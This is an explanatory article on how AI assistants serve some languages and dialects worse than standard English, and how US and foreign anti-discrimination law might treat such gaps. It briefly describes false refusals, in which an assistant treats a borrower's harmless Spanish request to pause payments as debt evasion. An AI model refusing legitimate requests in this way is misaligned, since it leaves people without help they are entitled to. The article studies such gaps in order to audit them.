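# Unequal AI assistant quality across languages as a discrimination problem

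## The quality gap between languages and the two kinds of discrimination claim

An AI assistant is a product that uses a language model to answer people's questions or carry out tasks in conversation. Many assistants work better in standard English than in other languages and dialects. A language gap is a difference in a stated measure of quality between two languages or dialects used with the same service. The language people speak is often related to where their families come from, so a language gap can become a discrimination problem. US law provides two different ways to argue that it is one.

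Suppose a lender employs bilingual telephone staff. Borrowers who have lost a job or fallen ill can call and ask in English or Spanish about hardship plans, which temporarily reduce or postpone their payments. The lender then replaces the staff with an AI assistant that explains the plans in both languages. The Spanish answers leave out a step, such as sending in proof of income before a deadline, more often than the English ones do. This can happen without anyone at the lender intending it, but a borrower who follows the Spanish answer exactly can still lose the plan.

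Two companies may share responsibility for the missing step. The developer builds the language model and decides which text it learns from. The deployer, here the lender, offers the assistant to its users. It picks the model, writes the model's instructions, supplies the documents about its plans, and decides whether a borrower can still reach a person. So the fault might lie in the model, or the lender might have given a good model a thorough English guide to hardship plans and a thin Spanish one. An auditor has to determine which happened, because the borrower has no way to tell.

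### How a model comes to serve one language worse

A language model is a program that learns to predict text. During training, the developer feeds it an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the internet, and it repeatedly predicts what comes next. After each prediction, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right continuation more likely. The model picks up grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning because they help it predict. It therefore gets better at whatever appears most often in its training text. If that text explains loan deferral thousands of times in English and a few dozen times in Spanish, the model has much less to draw on when it explains the same thing in Spanish.

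According to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, while some languages with hundreds of millions of speakers account for very few. Training text seems to be even more skewed toward English. Developers rarely publish the breakdown, so Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated it. They had several freely downloadable models write 100,000 passages each without a prompt, then used the mix of languages as a rough estimate of the mix in each model's training text. English made up 43 percent of a large public crawl of the web, but between 73 and 92 percent of the estimated training text of four widely used model families. Spanish made up 5.1 percent of the crawl and well under 1 percent of the estimate for three of the four families; for the fourth, Google's Gemma 3, it was 6.2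 percent. The method is crude, though its ranking of languages agreed fairly well with the published figures for one older model. The models were also small and dated from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages may not hold for the models a lender would buy today.

How much the imbalance hurts depends on the language and the task. Takase and Honda also gave four models the same school mathematics problems in eleven languages. Scores trailed English by about one to five points in Spanish and by 12 to 30 in Swahili. Arithmetic is a favourable case because a model that learns it in English can largely reuse it in other languages. On questions about Japanese culture, scores rose with the amount of training on Japanese text specifically. Explaining a US hardship plan in the words Spanish-speaking borrowers use probably falls somewhere between arithmetic and cultural knowledge, so a good Spanish mathematics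 score may not show that the lender's assistant can do it well.

Researchers call a language low-resource when little digital text in it is available for training models. The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how much text is available. Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist interviewed in Stanford HAI's *Closing the Digital Divide in AI* (2025), contrasted Swahili, which has 200 million speakers but too little digitised text, with Welsh, which has far fewer speakers but good digital records.

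The tokenizer is a second, more mechanical source of inequality. This program cuts text into tokens before the model processes it. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. Developers usually build the tokenizer's list of tokens by counting which chunks occur often in a sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, common English words stay whole while words in other languages break into fragments. For example, "delay" might be one token and the Spanish "aplazamiento" three or four.

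Fragmentation often goes with worse performance. *AmchiBias* (2026), a study of stereotypes in English and Konkani, cites a finding by Lundin and colleagues that more tokens per word predicted lower accuracy across 16 African languages. Earlier work had found that splitting English text into tokens in an unusual way hardly changes a model's answers. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) found that models are significantly more sensitive to such splits in languages that fragment more. But tokenization doesn't explain everything, as *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) cautions. A high token count is a good reason to test how well a model performs in a language, but it can't replace the test.

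After prediction training, a model will continue any text, helpfully or not, so the developer tunes it on sample conversations and on people's ratings of its answers. During tuning, the model learns habits such as listing every step in order or declining a dangerous request. If most of the samples and ratings are in English, it practices these habits mostly in English. The habits often carry over to other languages, but they may not carry over fully.

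### Four ways service can be worse

In a given language, an assistant can match its English performance in one respect and fall well short in another, so it helps to distinguish four kinds of worse service.

The most obvious is a wrong or incomplete answer. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) gives an invented example in which a user asks whether dolphins are fish or mammals. The assistant replies that it doesn't know when asked in Czech, but explains correctly when asked in English. The lender's missing step is arguably worse, because a person who gets four steps out of five, unlike one who is told "I do not know", has no reason to look elsewhere.

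Safeguards, the measures that keep an assistant from giving harmful help such as disclosing one borrower's account to another, may also fail more often in one language than in another. They can also cause false refusals, in which the assistant refuses to answer a legitimate and harmless request. For example, a borrower might ask in Spanish how to pause her payments, and the assistant might treat the question as an attempt to dodge a debt. A similar problem has occurred within English. Weidinger and colleagues pointed to research in which automatic filters for abusive language wrongly flagged African American English more often than other English.

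Developers commonly charge deployers by the token, and a model typically writes one token at a time, so the same answer costs more and takes longer in a language whose text is split into more tokens. In the scenario, the lender pays the extra cost, and the borrower waits longer for an answer. If the lender then caps the length of answers to save money, the borrower also gets an answer with a step missing.

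The last kind is disrespectful tone. Spanish, unlike English, makes the speaker choose between a familiar and a formal "you", and some borrowers in financial trouble will hear the familiar form from a lender as contempt. Machine translation also adds awkwardness. Koyejo told Stanford HAI that much of the older translated text comes from formal settings such as political gatherings, and that it sounds very odd in conversation.

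All four can stay hidden because users adapt. Weidinger and colleagues noted that people may switch to whichever language or dialect a tool handles best, and then nobody reports the problem. A Spanish-speaking borrower, for example, may give up and type in English without complaining. Switching to English may not solve her problem, either. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took real requests for help with writing, produced 190,911 English variants of differing fluency, and collected answers from 34 downloadable models. The overall quality of the answers differed substantially between the least and the most fluent prompts. The study tested writing help rather than loan advice, but its result weakens the argument that people can always use English.

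### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Each US anti-discrimination statute names certain protected characteristics, such as race, sex, religion or national origin, and forbids discrimination on those grounds.

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. The UNC School of Government's *Anti-Discrimination Law Under the Second Trump Administration* (2025) gives the example of an employer who announces that he doesn't like women in the workplace and will hire a man. The decision is unlawful because of the reason behind it.

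Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification, regardless of intent. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) gives the example of an employer that requires stockroom workers to be at least six feet tall. The rule applies to everybody but excludes far more women than men. The employer can defend it by showing that workers need to reach the shelves, and the applicants can answer that step stools would work just as well.

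If the lender steered Spanish speakers to an inferior assistant because it wanted fewer Mexican American customers, that would be disparate treatment. If it gave everyone the same assistant and the Spanish answers were worse, the natural claim is disparate impact. Most language gaps in AI look like disparate impact, since they come from training text and tuning rather than hostility. That puts the borrower in a weaker position, because some statutes don't allow impact claims at all and, according to the Congressional Research Service, a 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give enforcement of such claims low priority.

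### Why language fits the law badly

Both claims need a protected characteristic, and language usually isn't one. In *Chhim v. Spring Branch Independent School District*, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote of the main employment discrimination statute, "A person's language is not a listed category." The borrower therefore has to argue that language is a proxy for a protected characteristic, which means it stands in for that characteristic because the two go together.

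The usual objection is that people can learn a language but can't change where their family comes from. The Fifth Circuit's *Garcia v. Gloor* (1980) is the classic statement of it. Hector Garcia, a bilingual salesman at a Texas lumber business, lost his job partly for answering a colleague in Spanish despite a rule against it. The court ruled against him because he could have spoken English and chose not to. But it conceded that language might be as unchangeable as skin colour or birthplace for a person who speaks only one language or struggles in any other, and it left that person's claim open.

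So it matters who uses the lender's Spanish service. The people *Garcia* left aside have what the law calls limited English proficiency (LEP), meaning that their primary language isn't English and their ability to read, speak, write or understand English is limited. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, in *Language Access for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026), puts their number at about 27.6 million, or 8.7 percent of the US population over the age of five. That figure comes from a Census question and includes everyone whose household reports that they speak English less than "very well". In households that speak Spanish, 59 percent of people speak English very well and 23 percent speak it not well or not at all. So only some of the lender's Spanish-speaking borrowers are in Garcia's position.

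The Census question also covers only speaking, but a hardship plan is largely paperwork. Under the federal definitions for health programs, in the eCFR's *§ 92.4 Definitions*, a person may manage spoken English and still count as LEP for reading or writing.

Even among people with limited English proficiency, language and national origin match only loosely. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights notes that about 19 percent of them were born in the United States, including speakers of Native American languages. Many Americans of Mexican descent speak only English, so the lender's quality gap does not affect them.

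Official positions differ on how closely language is tied to national origin. In July 2025 the Office of the Attorney General told federal agencies in its memorandum *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (2025) that language proficiency "is not interchangeable with national origin or race", and that cases where language is a mere proxy for national origin are rare. The health definitions, however, count the linguistic characteristics of a national origin group as part of national origin. A patient with a complaint about a federally funded hospital's assistant could cite that wording directly, but the lender's borrower can't. The memorandum doesn't decide the borrower's case either, because it doesn't bind courts.

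Dialects complicate this further. A dialect is a variety of a language that a region or social group shares, with its own vocabulary, grammar and pronunciation. African American English, for example, is a dialect of English. The distinction between languages and dialects is partly political, and linguists don't rely on it much. Assistant quality can differ between dialects too. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) reports that Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, gave more incorrect answers to questions in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to the same questions in standard American English.

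Spanish is linked to national origin and African American English to race, while a rural or working-class dialect may not be linked to any protected characteristic. *Assuming Accent* (Han, 2026) argues that in employment cases judges tie accent to national origin and tend to overlook race, even where listeners imagine a foreign accent because the speaker looks Asian. That approach would be particularly ill-suited to a claim by a Black borrower whose dialect has nothing to do with foreign ancestry.

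Weidinger and colleagues described part of this problem in 2021. They observed that speech varies with social class and education, which discrimination law typically does not protect, so people whom a language model serves worse on these grounds may lack effective legal recourse in many countries. A borrower who speaks only Spanish is in a somewhat better position, because she can at least try to connect her language to a characteristic that the statutes name.

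## Which laws cover the service

The United States has no general law against serving people worse in one language than in another. It has separate statutes for credit, housing, employment, health care and federally funded services, and the states have their own. So the Spanish-speaking borrower's chances of winning a claim depend a good deal on her type of loan and where she lives. For each statute, an auditor needs to know whom it binds, whether it mentions language or only national origin, and whether a claimant can win by showing harm without proving intent.

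The law on whether discrimination must be intentional has changed most. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which announced a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. An executive order instructs federal agencies but can't amend a statute, overrule a court or change state law. Agencies have since rewritten many of their regulations, so disparate-impact liability has mostly disappeared where it rested on a regulation and survived where Congress or the Supreme Court established it. The table shows the law as of early December 2026.

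| Service | Whom the law binds | How language comes in | Is impact without intent enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit (Equal Credit Opportunity Act) | Creditors, for consumer and business loans | Through national origin | Not under the current federal regulation; lawsuits are pending |
| Housing and home loans (Fair Housing Act) | Landlords, sellers, mortgage lenders | Through national origin | Yes, under a 2015 Supreme Court decision |
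| Employment (Title VII) | Employers with 15 or more employees | Through national origin | Yes, under the statute itself |
| Federally funded services (Title VI) | Recipients of federal grants, loans and similar aid | Through national origin | Not in private suits; most major agencies have dropped it too |
| Health care (section 1557) | Nearly all providers and many insurers | The regulation names limited English proficiency | Intent is irrelevant to the duty of meaningful access |
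| Ordinary consumer products (state law) | Businesses open to the public | California names primary language; New Jersey uses national origin | Generally no in California, yes in New Jersey |

### Credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids creditors to discriminate in any aspect of a credit transaction on the basis of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, receipt of public assistance or the exercise of certain consumer rights. The Act does not list language. Regulation B, which implements the Act, defines a credit transaction to include dealings over an existing loan, so the Act covers a request to postpone payments.

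Under Regulation B from 1977 to 2026, a creditor could break the law without meaning to, a principle lawyers call the effects test. It comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court case that founded disparate-impact law in employment. Under the official commentary, a practice with a disparate impact could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the creditor couldn't reasonably meet as well by less harmful means. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* includes both the old and new wording. The center is an advocacy group that represents plaintiffs in a suit against the change, so its analysis supports one side.

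Even the old test fit the lender's assistant poorly. The regulation applied it to a creditor's "determination of creditworthiness", which means deciding who is a good risk. Explaining a hardship plan badly isn't such a decision. A borrower would have relied on the commentary's broader phrase, "creditor practice".

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, removed the effects test in a final rule published on 22 April 2026 and in force since 21 July. The CFPB also wrote into the regulation that the Act contains no such test. A neutral criterion that works as a proxy for a protected characteristic can still be unlawful, but only if the creditor designed or applied it intending to favour or harm people because of that characteristic.

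The same rule narrowed a ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. Suppose a prospective borrower asks in Spanish how to apply, and the assistant leaves out half the documents she needs. The old commentary covered "acts or practices" that could discourage a reasonable person on a prohibited basis, so she could have argued that running such an assistant was one. The new version covers only statements, including images, and only if the creditor knows or has reason to know that the statement would make a reasonable person expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected characteristic. An incomplete list of documents probably wouldn't create that expectation. But it could arise if the assistant invented a rule that only people born in the United States may apply, and a lender that never tested its Spanish answers might struggle to show that it had no reason to know.

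Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, Rise Economy and two firms that analyse lending for discrimination, BLDS and SolasAI, sued in the federal court in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the plaintiffs in *National Fair Housing Alliance v. CFPB* didn't seek a preliminary injunction, which could have suspended the rule during the case. Both sides have agreed to ask Judge Beryl Howell for a decision without a trial, mainly on the record the CFPB compiled when it made the rule. The last brief is due on 12 January 2027, so the case was still undecided in early December. Rouzer (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development corporations filed the other suit in the federal court in Massachusetts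 on 29 October.

The main dispute is over the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an anti-discrimination law allows disparate-impact claims when its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the actors' mindset, and when such claims fit the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act, for example, makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a dwelling because of race. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no comparable phrase. It forbids discrimination "on the basis of" the listed characteristics, and the CFPB concluded that this wording covers only intentional discrimination.

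NCLC replies that Congress modelled the Act on *Griggs*, as the Senate committee report shows. It adds that eight federal agencies jointly recognised impact claims in 1994, and that Congress has since amended the Act without ruling them out. This history carries some weight, but the present Supreme Court tends to give more to a statute's text than to committee reports. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the case to reach that Court and thinks the majority may well side with the CFPB.

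The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, urged the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to hold that the Act doesn't authorise impact liability at all. In August 2026 the court upheld judgment for the lender on an impact claim. The Chamber's own summary of the result, *Sixela Investment Group v. Hope Federal Credit Union* (2026), mentions no ruling on whether the Act authorises impact liability.

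A borrower can still sue under the Act and ask a judge to reject the CFPB's reading. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal courts no longer defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of a statute. But the Act also protects a creditor that follows an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. The lender would invoke that protection for anything it did after 21 July 2026, though relying on it for an assistant it never tested seems risky.

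### Housing and home loans

The outcome may differ if the borrower's loan is a mortgage. The Fair Housing Act covers loans for buying, building, improving or maintaining a home, and loans secured by a home, such as home equity lines of credit. It also applies to landlords, sellers and others in the housing market, so it could cover a letting agency whose assistant gives Spanish-speaking tenants incomplete instructions for an application. The Act prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, family status and disability, so language again matters only through its link to national origin.

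*Inclusive Communities* settled that claimants can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and no agency can undo that by changing a regulation. According to NCLC, the Court relied on the statute's language and purpose, its own earlier readings of similar laws, and Congress's acceptance of a view that all the federal appeals courts then shared.

An agency can, however, withdraw its rules for applying the decision. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2026) proposed to remove its disparate-impact regulation, which defines a discriminatory effect, describes when a practice is justified anyway, and allocates the burdens of proof. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026) notes that HUD did not declare disparate-impact claims invalid and would leave the test for them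 to the courts.

The removal was still a proposal in August, when HUD (2026) issued a supplemental notice and opened another 60 days of comment, limited to related changes to its rules for funding recipients. If HUD finalizes the removal, claimants will have to base their cases on court decisions, which may differ by region.

A lender's assistant might omit the same step for two Spanish-speaking customers, one with a mortgage and one with a car loan. The mortgage customer can bring a federal disparate-impact claim on well-settled authority, but the car-loan customer must first persuade a court to reject the current Regulation B. An auditor should therefore record which products the assistant handles before deciding which legal standard applies.

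### Employment

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal employment discrimination statute, bars employers with at least 15 employees from discriminating on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It protects applicants and employees but not the employer's customers, so it could apply to an assistant that explains job applications, shift rules or sick leave.

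Disparate impact is more secure under Title VII than anywhere else in federal law, because Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. Executive Order 14281 can make federal agencies less willing to pursue such cases, but workers can still bring their own after filing a complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII. Connecting language with national origin is harder. Most of the case law concerns employers who require staff to speak English, like Hector Garcia's employer in Texas. An assistant that offers Spanish and handles it badly is a different situation, because the employer can't say that it chose English for the workplace. An employee who reads little English would also be among the people whose claims *Garcia* left open.

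### Publicly funded services

Title VI of the same 1964 Act forbids discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in any program that receives federal financial assistance. It covers schools, city agencies, universities, transit authorities and many charities. Assistance can include grants, loans, property or loaned staff. According to HUD, agencies can't make Title VI rules for contracts of insurance or guaranty, so federal deposit insurance alone would not ordinarily make a bank subject to these rules.

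For decades, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 was the most promising federal law for people with limited English proficiency, because of *Lau v. Nichols* (1974). San Francisco's schools taught in English and gave no extra help to roughly 1,800 pupils of Chinese ancestry who didn't speak it. The Supreme Court held that giving these pupils the same teachers, books and curriculum as everyone else wasn't equal treatment, because they couldn't understand the lessons, and that denying them meaningful access could be national-origin discrimination. The reasoning carries over easily to AI, because a city can give every resident the same assistant and still serve some of them worse if it works poorly in their language.

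*Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) greatly weakened *Lau*. Alabama offered its driving-licence examination only in English, and Martha Sandoval sued under a federal regulation that barred funding recipients from using methods with discriminatory effects. The Supreme Court ruled, five to four, that private people can't sue to enforce such regulations. It reasoned that Title VI itself forbids only intentional discrimination, and it rejected the broader reading of the statute on which *Lau* had relied. The Justice Department now describes *Lau* as overruled. That is fair as a description of *Lau*'s reading of the statute, but *Sandoval* left the regulations standing and decided only who may sue over them.

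For the next 24 years, a resident with a disparate-impact complaint about a publicly funded service could take it to a federal agency but not to court. The administration has now closed most of the agency route too. The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations on 10 December 2025. The Department of Transportation (2026) followed in June 2026, and the Education Department in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced the same change on 23 July, effective immediately, and HUD proposed it in August.

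A complaint about a language gap would most naturally have relied on one of the deleted provisions, which barred recipients from choosing "criteria or methods of administration" that have the effect of subjecting people to discrimination because of their race, colour or national origin. Replacing telephone staff with an assistant is a method of administration in the ordinary sense. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of services for older people, concludes that people with impact claims against funding recipients are now "effectively without recourse under Title VI".

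In its notice, HUD explains why agencies think the repeal was necessary. It cites *Loper Bright* for the principle that an agency can't extend a statute beyond its best meaning, and *Sandoval* for the claim that Title VI's best meaning covers only intentional discrimination. HUD also argues that impact liability pushes recipients to sort people by race, which the Constitution forbids, to avoid bad statistics. That worry has little to do with a language gap, because a city can improve its Spanish answers for everyone who writes in Spanish without classifying anyone by race. The argument about the statute's meaning is harder to answer. Critics of the repeal would have to explain how regulations can prohibit conduct that the statute, as read in *Sandoval*, permits.

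The federal government has also withdrawn its guidance on language access. A 2000 executive order had required agencies to explain to funding recipients how to serve people with limited English proficiency. Executive Order 14224 of 1 March 2025, which made English the official language of the United States, revoked that order. The Justice Department then withdrew its 2002 guidance for recipients in a notice in the Federal Register (2025).

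In July 2025 the Office of the Attorney General promised replacement guidance within 180 days, or by January 2026. The Department of Justice also suspended its public website on the subject, according to its *Limited English Proficiency* (2025). The replacement still seems to have been missing a year later. On 14 July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security withdrew its own guidance and referred to forthcoming Justice Department guidance, according to Dynamic Language's *DHS Rescinded Its Title VI Language Access Guidance*. Dynamic Language sells translation services, so it has a commercial interest in stressing the duties that remain, but it quotes Homeland Security's reminder that recipients must still comply with Title VI.

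The withdrawn guidance was useful to auditors because it listed four factors for recipients to weigh: how many people with limited English proficiency they served, how often they dealt with them, how important the service was and what resources they had. A recipient can still use those factors to decide which languages to support, but it can no longer cite a current federal document to defend its decision. The Office of the Attorney General has encouraged agencies to consider AI and machine translation as cheaper ways to communicate with the same people.

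### Health care

A hospital, unlike the lender, faces a federal rule that mentions language directly. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act of 2010 prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs. According to HHS's *Section 1557*, the rule implementing it covers any health program or activity that receives HHS funding for any part of its work, federally run health programs, and the insurance marketplaces created by the Act. The National Health Law Program (2025), an advocacy group, says this covers virtually all entities in the health-care system.

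eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* requires a covered organisation to take reasonable steps to give meaningful access to each individual with limited English proficiency whom it is likely to serve or directly affect. The organisation's language assistance must be free, accurate and timely, and must protect the patient's privacy and independent decision-making.

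A Spanish-speaking patient can complain about her own access, because this duty is owed to "each individual". Unlike a complainant under a disparate-impact rule, she doesn't need to connect her language to national origin or prove that the assistant fails a whole group more often. The hospital's defence is that it took reasonable steps. In judging those steps, HHS must give substantial weight to the nature and importance of the program and the particular communication. A mistake in instructions for taking blood thinners should therefore count for more than a mistake in the cafeteria's opening hours.

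The rule also requires a qualified human translator to review machine translation when the text is critical to a person's rights, benefits or meaningful access, when accuracy is essential, or when the source material contains complex, non-literal or technical language. Most discharge instructions and consent forms would meet at least one of these conditions.

It is less clear how the review requirement applies to an AI assistant. If the hospital's system writes an answer in English and another program turns it into Spanish, that is machine translation, and a person can't review each answer before it appears in a live conversation. The hospital could have translators approve a fixed set of Spanish answers in advance, or pass important questions to a bilingual member of staff. If the model instead writes its answer directly in Spanish, the hospital might argue that it translated nothing, so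 the requirement doesn't apply. The wording doesn't settle this, though it would be strange if a hospital could avoid human review by buying a model that does both steps at once. Even if the argument succeeded, the general duty of meaningful access would remain.

These requirements still apply after the recent changes. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the section 1557 rule concerning gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) confirmed in June that the other provisions remain in force. The July repeal of disparate-impact liability affected only HHS's separate Title VI regulations. The National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* notes that the English-language order and the Attorney General's memorandum apply to federal agencies and do not alter the obligations of organisations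 that receive federal money, such as hospitals.

Enforcement is the weak point. HHS can investigate a complaint, but if a patient sues over the language rule, the defendant would probably argue, based on *Sandoval*, that private individuals can enforce the statute but not every duty an agency has added to it.

### State law and ordinary consumer products

No federal discrimination statute covers consumer products in general. The public accommodations rules in the Civil Rights Act of 1964 apply to places such as hotels, restaurants and theatres, and a chatbot subscription is none of these. Civil rights statutes from just after the Civil War protect the right to make contracts and hold property, but NCLC notes that they require proof of intentional discrimination. For a shopping assistant or a general-purpose chatbot, the relevant law is usually state law.

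California's Unruh Civil Rights Act comes closest to explicitly covering the problem, because it entitles everyone to full and equal services in business establishments of every kind, whatever their "primary language". A Spanish speaker in California can therefore complain of language discrimination without arguing that language stands in for national origin. But the California Supreme Court has read the Act as generally requiring intentional discrimination, so an unintended gap in quality normally falls outside it.

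Under section 51(h), the Unruh Act also doesn't require businesses to provide services or documents in a language other than English unless another law does. One such law requires businesses to translate certain contracts that they negotiate mainly in Spanish, Chinese, Tagalog, Vietnamese or Korean. A company can therefore offer an English-only assistant in California without breaching the Act. It's less clear that the company can offer the assistant in Spanish and knowingly make it worse. The company would argue that if it has no duty to provide Spanish, it can't breach the Act by providing mediocre Spanish. A customer would answer that section 51(h) excuses the absence of a service, but the rest of the Act governs the services a business chooses to sell. The customer has the stronger argument if the company deliberately treated languages differently, but she would still have to prove that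 it did.

New Jersey's Law Against Discrimination, by contrast, doesn't list language, so a claimant has to use national origin or a related characteristic. But the state's December 2025 rules make clear that a discriminatory impact can be enough for a claim, even without intent. The rules cover housing, employment, lending and public accommodations, specify who has to prove what, and address tools that a business buys from a vendor. The borrower with a car loan, whose federal claim is now doubtful, could bring an impact claim in New Jersey.

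Colorado's 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, defined algorithmic discrimination to include unlawful differential treatment or impact based on "limited proficiency in the English language". Under that definition, claimants would not have had to show that language discrimination amounts to national-origin discrimination. The law concentrated on systems that play a substantial part in important decisions, such as those about loans, jobs and housing, so an assistant that only explained a hardship plan might not have been covered. Colorado postponed the law and then, in May 2026, replaced it before its main duties took effect. The replacement, SB 26-189, takes effect in January 2027 and exempts many general chatbots. Compliance checklists should therefore no longer include the 2024 definition.

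By NCLC's count, every state except Mississippi has a statute against credit discrimination, and some list more protected groups than federal law does. NCLC singles out California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as having strong laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a credit decision with a disparate impact may break state law, and in May 2026 Maryland amended its housing law to cover discriminatory effects. In September, fourteen state attorneys general announced that they would continue to enforce federal and state civil rights protections in areas including lending, housing and health care (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). A lender that uses one assistant nationwide has to meet the strictest of these laws or run different versions in different states, and testing once to the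 strictest standard will often be cheaper.

### Outside the United States

European Union law has the same difficulty with proxies but does not require proof of a hostile motive. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 covers employment, social protection, health care, education, and goods and services available to the public, including housing. It prohibits indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral practice puts people of a racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim.

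The directive doesn't list language as a prohibited ground of discrimination. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights does, but it binds EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law, so it gives a customer little direct help against a private company.

The EU's Court of Justice has treated language as one of the marks of an ethnic group, along with nationality, religion and cultural background. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender asked a car buyer for extra proof of identity because his driving licence showed that he was born in Bosnia. The court found no discrimination on the ground of ethnic origin, because a single characteristic, such as country of birth, isn't enough to establish ethnicity. A borrower who relied only on her language would face a similar objection. She would do better to show that the assistant fails a particular ethnic community that shares other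 characteristics besides its language.

Wales and Quebec avoid the proxy problem by protecting a named language. Under the Welsh Language (Wales) Measure 2011, public bodies such as councils and health boards must follow standards enforced by a Welsh Language Commissioner. A typical standard for websites requires every Welsh page to be fully functional and forbids treating Welsh less favourably than English. If a council puts an assistant on its website and the Welsh answers leave out steps that the English ones include, a resident can complain about that difference regardless of her ancestry or the council's intent. The standards mostly bind public bodies, so they would give a customer of a private bank in Cardiff no comparable right.

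Quebec's Charter of the French Language requires businesses that offer consumers goods or services to respect their right to be informed and served in French. It also has a rule on software that long predates modern AI assistants. A supplier may offer software in another language if the French version has at least equivalent technical characteristics and is available on terms no less favourable. The French version's price may be higher only where it reflects higher production or distribution costs. It's debatable whether an assistant that runs on a company's servers counts as software under this rule, but the standard is close to what a parity audit measures. It also allows for the extra cost of a language that splits into more tokens.

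Both laws protect only the languages their legislatures chose. If an assistant works well in French and English but badly in Spanish, a Spanish speaker in Montreal can't use the Charter. She would instead have to argue that her language is a proxy for her ethnic or national origin.

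## When a language gap is disparate treatment

To win a claim of disparate treatment, the Spanish-speaking borrower has to show that the lender acted because of her national origin or a proxy for it. She needs evidence of why the lender set up its service as it did, because even a very bad answer in Spanish doesn't prove this. Under California's Unruh Act, she wouldn't have to argue that language is a proxy for national origin, but she would generally still have to prove intent.

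Intentional discrimination doesn't require malice. A lender that turned away Mexican American borrowers because it sincerely believed they defaulted more often would still be treating them worse because of their national origin. The case is harder when a lender sorts customers by a criterion that is neutral on its face, such as preferred language. The claim then depends on why the lender chose that criterion, as it does under the current Regulation B.

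### Knowing about a harm and intending it

The leading case on the difference is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). In 1971 Helen Feeney, a Massachusetts state employee, earned the second-highest exam score for a job with the Board of Dental Examiners. But state law ranked every qualifying veteran above every non-veteran, so she dropped to sixth, behind five men, and a veteran with a lower score got the job. She sued under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

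Feeney argued that people intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions, and that legislators must have known that most veterans were men. The Court agreed that they knew, but held that a discriminatory purpose requires more than awareness of the consequences. The decision-maker must have "selected or reaffirmed" a course of action at least partly "because of," not merely "in spite of," its harm to a group. Feeney lost because Massachusetts wanted to reward veterans and accepted the harm to women.

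A manager at the lender might read that the Spanish answers omit a step twice as often as the English ones and launch the assistant anyway to save money. The same reasoning would protect that manager, who would have acted in spite of the harm. *Feeney* concerned a state legislature and the Constitution, but courts have also applied its definition of intent to claims under statutes, including Title VI.

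*Feeney* still lets claimants use a rule's effect as evidence of discrimination. A court first asks whether the rule is neutral at all. If no neutral reason could plausibly explain the effect, the effect itself is evidence that the rule really sorts people by the protected characteristic. A footnote adds that when harm to a group is inevitable, a judge can draw a strong inference that the decision-maker wanted it, though other evidence can defeat that inference. In Massachusetts the other evidence was strong, because the state had always offered the preference to women who had served. Justice Marshall dissented, arguing that a wish to help one group doesn't rule out a wish to hold another back, and that lawmakers often act for several reasons at once.

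Justice Stevens agreed with the majority, mostly because the law disadvantaged about 1.9 million men as well as 3 million women. He thought that was too many men for a law aimed at women. An auditor studying a language gap can similarly count the people outside the protected group who get the worse service.

### The Synchrony and American Express orders

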